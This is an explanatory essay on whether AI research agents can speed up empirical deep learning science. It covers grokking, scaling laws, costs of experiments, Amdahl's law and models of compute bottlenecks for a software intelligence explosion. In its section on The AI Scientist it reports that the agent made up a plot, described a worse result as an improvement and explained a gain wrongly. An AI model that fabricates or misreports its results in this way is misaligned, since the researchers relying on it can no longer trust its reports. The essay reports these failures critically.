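# Can AI research agents speed up the empirical science of deep learning?

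## What is empirical deep learning science, and what would an AI agent do in it?

Empirical deep learning science uses experiments to study how neural networks train, what they learn and why they generalise, meaning why they do well on data they weren't trained on. It aims to explain neural networks, whereas much other research aims to improve their performance. People easily confuse the two because one experiment can often serve either purpose. Nearly every experiment in this science is a computer program, which raises the question of how much of the work a research agent could do. A research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments with software tools, then decides what to do next.

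### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, a researcher collects examples of inputs with their right answers and defines a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The weights start out random. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

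θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this update thousands or millions of times. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher picks before training. Another hyperparameter, weight decay, penalizes large weights and so pulls them towards zero throughout training.

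The researcher also holds some examples back from the training data. The network's accuracy on this held-out test data (or validation data) shows whether it has learned a rule or only memorised answers. Large networks can memorise even randomly labelled examples, yet they usually generalise, and much of the field is motivated by the old question of why.

### Three phenomena

In deep learning science, a phenomenon is a repeatable pattern in training or in trained networks that calls for an explanation. One example is grokking, a network's sudden improvement on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 like hours on a clock. The network trained on half of all the equations and got nearly all of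 those right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss or performance from its size, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is size, data or compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss never goes below, and α sets how fast the loss falls towards it. In language models α is often small. If α is 0.08, ten times the compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by only about 17%. Kaplan and colleagues found precise scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that they left the embedding layers, which turn words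 and positions into numbers, out of their counts of weights and compute, whereas the later Chinchilla study counted everything. Even a precise law therefore depends on what researchers choose to count. α can also change from one regime to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local empirical models.

Classical statistics predicts that test error will fall as a model grows, then rise as the model starts to fit noise. In some experiments the error then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with image classifiers trained on data in which 15% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Researchers disagree about how much attention the phenomenon deserves. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in plain linear models and traces it back to work three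 decades before deep learning researchers took it up. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of real language models, but credits it with prompting a wide rethinking of how model complexity relates to generalisation. Double descent was therefore worth studying despite its little practical relevance, which would have been hard to predict from the error curve alone.

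### The research cycle, on grokking

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the steps of a machine-learning experiment: generate ideas, form a hypothesis, design the experiment, acquire data, run the experiment, interpret the results, and write the report. The list has no separate step for choosing what to study.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for studying the mechanisms inside AI models. Four specialised agents, all running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, take turns under a central orchestrator. The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a working loop, saves the agents' plans and results in files so that an interrupted run can resume. The developers claim that the system proposes better hypotheses and runs experiments more reliably than Claude Code, a general coding agent.

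Somebody has to notice a pattern first. In the division runs, validation loss got worse from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it recovered. Training scripts commonly stop when validation loss gets worse, and one that did so here would have ended the run far too early to show grokking. An agent can easily log every curve and flag the odd ones, but only in runs that a person or the agent itself saw reason to continue.

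The next step is choosing what to study. Besides the delay, which became the subject of many later papers, Power and colleagues reported that the network never generalised on some operations, even with 95% of the equations in the training set, and that its internal representation of the numbers sometimes formed a circle. They argued that these tiny datasets were worth studying because the experiments run quickly on a single graphics processor and separate memorising from generalising far more sharply than natural data do. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what will prove useful to theory, which no measurement available at the time could settle. In *Mechanist*, humans set the scientific objective and the evaluation criteria, so they still do much of this step.

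Researchers quickly proposed hypotheses about grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a competition between two internal mechanisms, or circuits. The memorising circuit forms quickly, while the generalising circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards the generalising circuit. The hypothesis agent in *Mechanist* would start such work by searching a graph of 13,000 studies on AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from 26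 fields.

Varma and colleagues then looked for a consequence of their hypothesis that could turn out false. The memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra training example, while the generalising circuit does not, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. A network that has already grokked should then lose its ability to generalise when training continues on a subset below that size, even though the subset contains nothing new. The loss should be abrupt, and its extent should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Nobody had reported this behaviour, which they named ungrokking. An experiment agent can turn such a prediction into a specification of data, models, methods and metrics. Deriving the prediction is harder, I would guess for people as much as for agents. A plan that only repeated grokking under more settings could not have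 shown the hypothesis to be false.

Writing and running the code is mostly repetition. Varma and colleagues trained networks to perfect test accuracy on modular addition, then continued training them on subsets of the data of many sizes. Below a threshold size, test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero, an effect called ungrokking, and the curves for different weight decays were almost identical. They also trained 200 networks on datasets near the threshold size to look for semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling accuracy, and found at least six clear cases. Their theory allowed semi-grokking but didn't require it, so ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory. The *Mechanist* experiment agent would write such code using a library of 32 standard methods and run a small sanity check before the full batch.

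Interpreting results takes judgment. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) offers a formula for the grokking delay and tests it at eight strengths of weight decay, with ten random starting points each. No network grokked at the two weakest settings. All of them did at the four middle settings, about six times sooner at the strongest of the four than at the weakest. Above that, grokking became rare and then vanished. If the formula explained the delay completely, a suitably adjusted delay would stay constant over the middle range. It fell by about 30%, from 625 to 434, though the final value is noisy. Some readers will call the formula a good approximation, and others will think it is missing a term. A verification agent can check that reported numbers trace back to completed runs and that conclusions hold for a different model or dataset. Both checks are valuable, but they don't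 determine how much the adjusted delay can vary before the formula should be rejected or revised.

The last step is deciding what to do next. Varma and colleagues said the biggest gap in their account was that it relies on weight decay, while grokking also occurs without it, as it did in the famous division run. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, took up that gap with a model simple enough to solve. In their model, one core feature determines the label exactly but has a small amplitude ε. Hundreds of noise features carry no information about the label but correlate with it by chance in a finite training set. The weights on the noise features adjust quickly and fit the training data, while the weight on the core feature grows over a time of order 1/ε, so generalisation arrives late even without weight decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026)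 instead derives the delay from weight decay, and finds on an 84-by-90 grid of trained networks that the time to generalise scales inversely with the product of learning rate and weight decay. Both accounts can be right about their own settings. Gning and Dohmatob stress that similar learning curves can come from distinct mechanisms, so grokking may have several explanations.

In *Mechanist*, an iteration agent, aided by a separate review from GPT-5.4, sends weak hypotheses or experiments back for revision. The loop ends when the conclusions are reliable and robust or the revision budget runs out, regardless of whether the conclusions are worth having.

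### Scores, regularities and explanations

Raising a score is the easiest goal to give a machine. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that, according to its developers, reached a target loss in language-model training 1.9 times faster than Autoresearch, a single-agent system. Such work is hill-climbing, in which agents repeatedly change the method and keep the changes that improve the score, and it can succeed without anyone learning why those changes helped.

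Finding a regularity means finding a pattern that holds across many runs, such as a scaling law. An automatic measurement can grade part of this too, by checking whether a formula predicts new runs, so agents can search for such formulas. Explaining a regularity means saying why it holds and where it should stop holding. The explanation may not improve any model; ungrokking made nothing faster or cheaper. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives another example of an explanation. It works out the algorithm inside a network that had grokked modular addition, and shows that the network converts addition into rotation about a circle. The algorithm grows gradually during training, even though accuracy jumps suddenly, and the memorising components disappear later.

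### Learning mechanics

The fullest recent statement of what explanation should look like comes from fourteen researchers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April, argue that a theory is already emerging, and they support this with five strands of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Deep linear networks, which lack the usual nonlinear parts, learn the strongest components of a task first, and realistic networks often show a similar bias towards simple functions.
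- Very large networks become simpler in the limit. At infinite width, depending on how the weights scale, a network either keeps its internal features nearly fixed ("lazy" training) or develops new ones ("rich" training).
- Simple empirical laws describe aggregate quantities. Scaling laws belong here, as does the tendency of the loss surface's sharpest curvature to rise to about 2/η under full-batch gradient descent and then hover there.
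- Researchers can disentangle hyperparameters. With the right scaling rules, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network stays near its best value on a wide one.
- Different systems converge on similar results. Two differently built image generators, given the same random noise, can produce nearly identical pictures.

Researchers have a good account of why the curvature settles near 2/η, but they still don't know why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

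Simon and colleagues name the emerging theory "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that relate forces to motion. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. In practice this means deriving quantitative claims from the training process itself, checking them with simple repeatable measurements, and stating where they fail. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. Experiments on modular arithmetic take little compute, but the task is small and handcrafted, so an agent could run thousands of sound experiments on it and learn little that carries over to realistic networks. However, they also count solvable models of modular arithmetic among the useful ones.

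The paper says little about AI doing this research. One objection it addresses is that AI will understand itself before people do. It replies that theory is already useful, that AI working in isolation seems unlikely to suddenly solve the field, and that breakthroughs will more probably come from human scientists working with AI. It adds that human oversight of AI calls for a theory people can read. The paper doesn't test any research agent, so these are expectations.

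The best argument for automating deep learning science is that its experiments suit agents. They are written in code, their results can be checked, and every weight, gradient and loss value in a network can be measured. Simon and colleagues call the experiments "unusually easy to design, replicate, and interrogate", with low cost and fast turnaround. An agent that can write a correct training script can test an idea, discard it and test another, and the result does not depend on anybody's opinion of the idea.

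The opposing claim draws on the same paper. Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity, and they tell newcomers to value understanding over benchmark scores. If progress depends mainly on choosing the right quantities and phenomena to study and the right predictions to test, then the scarce input is research taste, the ability to pick questions, hypotheses and experiments that turn out to matter. Agents without it would produce many accurate measurements that explain very little.

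## Are deep learning experiments cheap enough to make the science fast?

Many deep learning experiments are cheap. A grokking experiment can finish within minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), and a research agent can start the next one immediately. But experiments on large models can cost thousands of times more, and running experiments is only one part of research.

### Why the experiments suit agents

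*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from first idea to finished paper. The researchers focused on machine learning because its experiments typically happen entirely on a computer. An agent that can edit files and start programs can carry out such an experiment from beginning to end.

Many runs are also short, so a bad idea wastes little time, and some mistakes can be caught almost immediately. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that must try every new training script for a couple of steps before it launches the real run. Zhang reports that these dry runs stopped 18% of planned experiments, often because of missing software imports or arrays of the wrong shape.

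Deep learning researchers can control the conditions of an experiment almost exactly. Two networks can start from the same weights, see the same examples in the same order and differ only in weight decay, so a difference in the result almost certainly comes from weight decay. Small differences can still creep in because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences sometimes grow during training. Even so, the control is closer than in biology, where researchers can't raise the same animal twice under different conditions.

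A researcher can repeat an experiment by changing the one line of code that sets the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, including the starting weights. If the test of the norm-separation formula for grokking had used only one seed at each strength of weight decay, its author could easily have missed that grokking becomes rare before it vanishes.

Researchers can also inspect every weight. They can save all the weights at every training step, or delete one component of the network and measure what changes. Nanda and colleagues used this access to work out how a network adds numbers by rotation. But access doesn't guarantee understanding, especially in a large language model with billions of weights.

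Finally, agents can build on a lot of public code. In one of its two modes, The AI Scientist starts from a template that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm, so it only has to write the changes. But an error in widely used code can affect every study that builds on it.

Biomedical research has few of these advantages. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. It contrasts biomedical research with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often verify a candidate solution as soon as a model proposes it. In those fields, systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Deep learning science falls between the two, because a training run produces results quickly but they are seldom enough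 to answer the whole question.

### What a hundred runs cost

Suppose an agent studies how weight decay and the amount of training data affect grokking. It tries 5 values of weight decay and 4 fractions of the data, with 5 seeds for each combination, which makes 100 runs. If each run takes 10 minutes and a GPU costs $2 an hour, the study uses about 17 GPU-hours and costs about $33. With 100 GPUs, the study would take 10 minutes.

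At 1,000 GPU-hours per run, the same design costs $200,000, and each run takes more than five days on a machine with 8 GPUs. A researcher would probably cut the number of seeds first. Using a single seed would reduce the cost to $40,000, but then nobody could tell a real effect of weight decay from random variation in the starting weights.

The main benefit of the $33 study is that the agent can afford to rerun it if the first design is bad. If the chosen values of weight decay are all too weak to produce grokking, the agent can choose new ones and pay another $33. If the study cost $200,000, somebody would have to get the range roughly right beforehand, which takes judgment that agents may lack.

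An agent can cost much less than the hardware it uses. Zhang reports paying $0.08 to $0.16 a day for the language model, because the system does not call it while a network trains. A GPU at $2 an hour costs $48 a day. Agents that reason at length between experiments cost far more than Zhang's, but for large training runs the hardware will usually still cost more than the agent.

Each of Zhang's projects also completed only two to four experiments a day, because training took up 90–99% of a typical cycle. These were ordinary projects in areas such as image generation, with runs lasting hours. Some deep learning experiments do take only ten minutes, but much of the field's research uses longer ones.

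### When findings from small models carry over

Some behaviour can't be studied in small networks because it doesn't occur in them. A network trained only on modular addition, for example, can't follow instructions or learn a new task from examples in its prompt. Studying those abilities requires a language model of some size, though not necessarily one of the largest.

Other behaviour seems to require a large model only because of how it is scored. If a test counts an answer as right only when all ten of its words are right, and a model gets each word right with independent probability p, the model passes with probability p^10. At p = 0.5 it passes about once in 1,000 attempts, at p = 0.8 about 11% of the time, and at p = 0.95 about 60% of the time. A plot of pass rate against model size may therefore show an ability appearing suddenly, even if p rose steadily. An agent that measured p could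 find the trend in much smaller and cheaper models.

Findings carry over most safely from small networks to large ones when researchers have tested them at several sizes and adjusted the settings that depend on size, such as the learning rate. A learning rate that works well for a narrow network can be bad for a wide one unless researchers adjust it with scaling rules. An agent that skipped this adjustment could compare two methods on a large network and end up measuring which one a bad learning rate harms less.

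The ranking of two methods can also reverse with scale. Suppose one method's excess loss (its loss above the floor) is C^(−0.05), where C is compute, and another's is 1.2 × C^(−0.07). The second method's excess loss is 20% higher at C = 1 and about 9% higher at C = 100. It falls below the first method's at around C = 9,000, and is 17% lower by C = 100 million. An agent that tests at one small size will reject the method that is better at scale. An agent that tests at several small sizes can see the gap closing, if the differences between seeds are smaller than the gap.

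This may be common. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from using a handful of changes at larger scale, where they help more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that better algorithms for language-model pretraining cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 8 at small scale and 98 at the frontier. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, considers the transfer of improvements from small to large models a crux in the debate on how fast AI could improve itself, and adds that, roughly, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

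All of this evidence is about methods that make training more efficient, and explanations could carry over better or worse than those methods do. Power and colleagues' network trained on fewer than 5,000 division equations, seeing them many thousands of times, whereas large language models see much of their training text only a few times. Varma and colleagues' account of competing circuits might still describe something important in language models, but someone would have to test it there.

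A sensible compromise is to explore with small networks and use large runs to test only a few predictions. In the example above, an agent could do its first 100 runs for $33, then test the most informative prediction in five runs of 1,000 GPU-hours each, for $10,000 in total. Many research groups could afford this, but the agent would need to pick the right five runs.

### Three meanings of "checkable"

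People who call deep learning experiments checkable may mean that one can check whether the code runs, whether a prediction matches the data, or whether an explanation is right.

The computer reports a crash within seconds, but code that runs can still test the wrong thing. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the common failures of The AI Scientist, along with underdeveloped ideas and a lack of rigour. For example, an agent's script might pass the weight-decay setting under a name that the training software ignores. All 100 runs would finish and produce plausible curves, but none would test the effect of weight decay.

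Checking a prediction takes more runs, which is much easier when each run takes little compute. Varma and colleagues could test their prediction of ungrokking on data subsets of many sizes because each network was small.

Cheap runs also make it easy to find patterns that aren't there. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The agent should expect five false successes and has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one. If it reruns those five with new seeds, it should expect an average of only 0.25 false successes to remain. Because runs are cheap, the agent can fix most of the problem this way, as long as it also reports how many changes it tried.

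Checking whether an explanation is right is much harder, because different explanations can predict the same curve. A hundred more curves showing late generalisation would fit both Gning and Dohmatob's account of grokking and the one based on weight decay. To learn which account applies to a particular network, an agent needs an experiment for which the two predict different results, such as retraining that network without weight decay. That experiment costs a few cents. The difficult part is noticing that it would distinguish the two accounts, and even then, the true explanation could be one that nobody has proposed.

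*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives some direct evidence that experiment design matters more than hardware for present agents. It reports a rerun of eight research topics with the agent Codex, using faster GPUs and three trials per topic. The average review score of the agent's papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, with no consistent improvement, and the study concludes that experiment design was the limiting factor. Eight topics is a small sample, and the study also finds that automated reviewers give agents' papers too much credit. A small real gain could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a large one seems unlikely.

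### How much faster the whole cycle gets

Speeding up one stage of research leaves the other stages as slow as before. If stage i takes a share f_i of the total time and becomes s_i times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f_1/s_1 + f_2/s_2 + … + f_n/s_n)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher spends 20% of the time choosing what to study, 40% coding, 25% running experiments and 15% interpreting results. Real projects vary widely. The table gives the time each stage would take, as a share of the original total.

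| Stage | Original time | Coding 20 times faster | Interpreting 5 times faster as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coding | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Running | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interpreting | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | about 1.6 | 2 |

Making coding instantaneous would barely raise the overall speed-up above 2, because coding already takes only 2% of the original time. Running experiments ten times faster, perhaps by using more GPUs at once, would raise it to about 3.6. If choosing a question takes as long as it does now, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 5.

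For projects like Zhang's, the possible speedup is much smaller. If training takes 90% of each cycle, infinitely fast thinking and coding would make the cycle only about 11% faster. With tiny networks, training takes little of the cycle, and most of the remaining time goes into choosing experiments and interpreting results.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that a discovery takes the same number of cycles as before. Agents could change both. A hundred agents can work on a hundred questions at once, which multiplies the number of results even if each result takes just as long. But agents with poor judgment may need more cycles, and if they need twice as many for each useful finding, the twofold speed-up in the table disappears.

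### Can more thinking replace compute?

The formula also leaves out that researchers can respond to slow experiments by thinking harder and running fewer of them. If thinking can replace compute, a large supply of agents could speed up research even with a fixed number of GPUs. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits output.

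Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for companies that develop AI. Their question was whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress in software without any new hardware. They model the improvement of algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as A grows, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many people work in parallel. The function F combines compute and labour, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, runaway progress requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, which they find implausible because human researchers could then have produced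 runaway progress by themselves.

They inferred σ from what companies bought. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company has a reason to use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This first model gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

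The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces K with the number of such experiments a company can run, x × K/T, where T is the compute used to train its models. The factor x represents the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. This model gives σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

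The two estimates differ because they count different things as an experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so much that an experiment of frontier size became more expensive. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. This shift suggests that compute and labor are substitutes if an experiment is a fixed amount of compute, but complements if it is a training run of frontier size.

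Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The level of the ratio matters less than changes in it, since a constant error wouldn't affect σ. But the level is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may define these categories differently.

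Whitfill and Wu say that their robustness checks all gave qualitatively similar results. That is fair for the second model, whose estimates stay near or below zero. The first model's results are less robust. With data from 2020 onwards it gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. With a different calculation of compute prices it gives 0.89, which is below 1 and so indicates complements. In favour of the second model, Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the first model changed its estimate a lot, which shouldn't have happened if the first model were right.

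Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months earlier, had already given reasons to doubt a tight limit. One study found a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Forethought's version of the model, which gives compute and labour equal weight, that value would cap AI software progress at about six times its present speed, however many brilliant AI researchers were added. Forethought considers a cap that low implausible. Researchers can stop bad experiments early, design better ones and extrapolate from smaller ones, while a washing-machine factory has no close equivalent. The manufacturing data also cover only increases in the number of workers, whereas AI systems may also become smarter and faster. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same GPUs can run more experiments at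 a given level of capability.

The second model leaves out that last benefit because it assumes that companies also use better algorithms to train more capable models, so the experiments they need also grow. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but Epoch AI's point about scale weakens it. If much of the measured progress came from a few old ideas working better in larger models, that progress could have continued even while researchers found fewer new ones.

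In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill examine an intermediate case by assuming that σ is 1. They estimate how much compute matters from its share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. With compute fixed, the combined research input then grows only with the cube root of labour. Ten times as much labour gives about 2.2 times the input, and a thousand times as much gives 10 times. For most purposes, that would be a large acceleration, but it would still be far smaller than the increase in the number of agents.

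Newer work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive and ask AI companies to publish how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves out experimental compute.

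*TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, tests the idea more directly. In one version, the model Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or the current experiment had finished. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the same model without this requirement, but its total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have helped a lot, a little or not at all.

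Which of Whitfill and Wu's two models better fits deep learning science probably depends on the research question. The first seems closer for explaining grokking in a tiny network, since those experiments don't need to grow with the largest language models. The second may be closer for explaining how large language models learn from their prompts. However, both estimates come from companies trying to build better products, which may spend their money quite differently from scientists looking for explanations.

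Better science could also loosen the limit. Whitfill and Wu treat x, the benefit of extrapolating from small runs, as fixed. More reliable scaling laws would raise x, and replacing a large experiment with a small one frees compute for other experiments.

Ho and Whitfill recommend finding out by experiment, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They admit that most organisations couldn't run such tests at frontier scale. A trial on small networks would be cheap. Giving 20 agents $33 of GPU time each and another 20 agents $330 each would cost about $7,300, plus the cost of running the agents. Judging which of the 40 agents had explained the most would be harder than funding the trial.

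## What did the first automated research systems find?

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university researchers, was the first well-known attempt to automate the whole research cycle. Grokking was one of the first topics its developers gave it. The system turned ideas into finished papers for a few dollars each. Some of the ideas about grokking were reasonable, but the developers advised readers not to take the results at face value. Later versions run more reliable experiments, though people still choose the topics and catch many of the mistakes.

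### From an idea to a paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that starts from a code template and one or two seed ideas, which people supply. It then takes six steps:

1. **Idea.** A language model proposes an experiment, taking account of its earlier ideas, and scores the proposal for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. **Novelty search.** The model queries Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
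3. **Code edits.** Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, changes the template to carry out the idea.
4. **Experiments.** The system runs the code. After a crash or time-out, Aider can try up to four repairs. After each completed experiment it takes notes and plans the next one, up to a total of five.
5. **Paper.** Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section, then searches for references.
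6. **Review.** Another model, GPT-4o, grades the paper by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

A run of about 50 ideas took 12 hours on eight GPUs, and each finished paper cost $10 to $15. That price can't include the GPUs. At $2 an hour for each GPU, they would add about $190 to a run, but a run with a cheap language model cost only about $10 in total.

### The grokking papers

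The grokking template trained a small transformer on four modular arithmetic tasks, with three random seeds per task. It recorded the losses and the number of steps needed to reach perfect validation accuracy. The agent could rewrite any of this code, including the network, data, training procedure and measurements. Lu and colleagues considered this template better suited to open-ended study than their other two, because an agent could investigate when grokking occurs instead of only trying to improve performance. They ran the template with four language models.

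| Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments completed | Papers | Mean review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 | 3.44 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 51 | 22 | 13 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 46 | 38 | 36 | 3.13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 36 | 30 | 30 | 2.00 |

About half of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ideas became papers, and most of the others failed at the experiment stage. The novelty figures mean little because each model judged its own ideas. No grokking paper scored above 5, while accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6.

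Lu and colleagues discuss four of the papers. One compared ways of setting the starting weights and found that two led to much faster grokking than the usual defaults. Another found that grokking came sooner when the higher layers had larger learning rates. Both findings are regularities that still need to be explained.

In the third paper, the agent sped up grokking by adding copies of the training equations with the two numbers either swapped, turning 3 + 5 into 5 + 3, or negated. Lu and colleagues called the experiments generally well executed and the result unsurprising, and noted that the related-work section was missing. Some of the apparent speed-up could also come from memorised answers, unless the agent removed test equations that matched the altered copies. If a random half of all addition equations is in the training set, there is a 50% chance that a held-out equation such as 5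 + 3 has its swapped version, 3 + 5, in that set. Swapping then shows the network the test question with its answer. If the agent can combine swapping with negation, the chance rises to 87.5%.

The fourth paper, *Grokking Through Compression*, came closest to proposing an explanation. A network that has found the rule can store it instead of memorising every answer. The paper therefore linked grokking to minimum description length, the principle that the best account of the data is the one that takes the least space to write down. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back on the project, describes the idea as tracking the network's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. No method can calculate that length in general, so an experiment needs a substitute.

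The agent estimated description length by counting the weights above a threshold, and this count did correlate with grokking. Lu and colleagues thought the idea particularly interesting but poorly executed. They wanted other estimates of description length and basic ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. The agent also failed to write the related-work section and made up a plot.

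The number of weights above a threshold is a weak measure of compression. In a transformer, doubling all the weights in certain matrices and halving those in the next can leave every output unchanged, but it will usually change the count. Weight decay also shrinks weights, so a falling count would fit Varma and colleagues' account of competing circuits just as well as compression. A better test would measure, at several points in training, how few bits per weight the network needs to keep its accuracy.

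The automated reviewer gave the compression paper a 3, the lowest of the four scores, and the augmentation paper a 5. The 3 may be fair to the compression paper's execution, but ranking the papers by score would have put its idea last.

A paper from another template, on diffusion models, shows how an agent can get a real improvement but explain it wrongly. These models generate data by gradually removing noise. The agent split the network into a global branch and a local branch, and error on one dataset fell by 12.8%. The agent attributed this to the local branch working on an enlarged version of the input. But because of a coding error, that branch used only two of the four enlarged dimensions, as many as the original input had. Lu and colleagues suspected that the network had gained from having two parts that could specialise. The same paper also described a result that was 3.3% worse as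 an improvement.

"The AI Scientist: Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery" compares its system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it worked. It advises readers to treat the system's papers as hints to follow up.

### Tree search

The first system edited its code in a single sequence, with each experiment building on the one before. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) replaced this sequence with a tree search and removed the need for a human-written template. Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its script, results and plots. The system marks a node as buggy if its script crashes or if a model that can read images flags its plots as misleading or unclear. It may then try to repair a buggy node or improve a working one. A language model chooses which working nodes to extend, based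 on performance, training curves and plots.

The search has four stages: build a basic version, tune the hyperparameters, carry out the main research plan, and run ablations. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. At the end of each stage, the system repeats the best experiments with new random seeds, which helps expose lucky results.

Tree search makes it more likely that an experiment will run and that a bad early choice won't ruin the project. It helps much less with choosing a research question, because the system does that before the search begins.

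### The workshop paper

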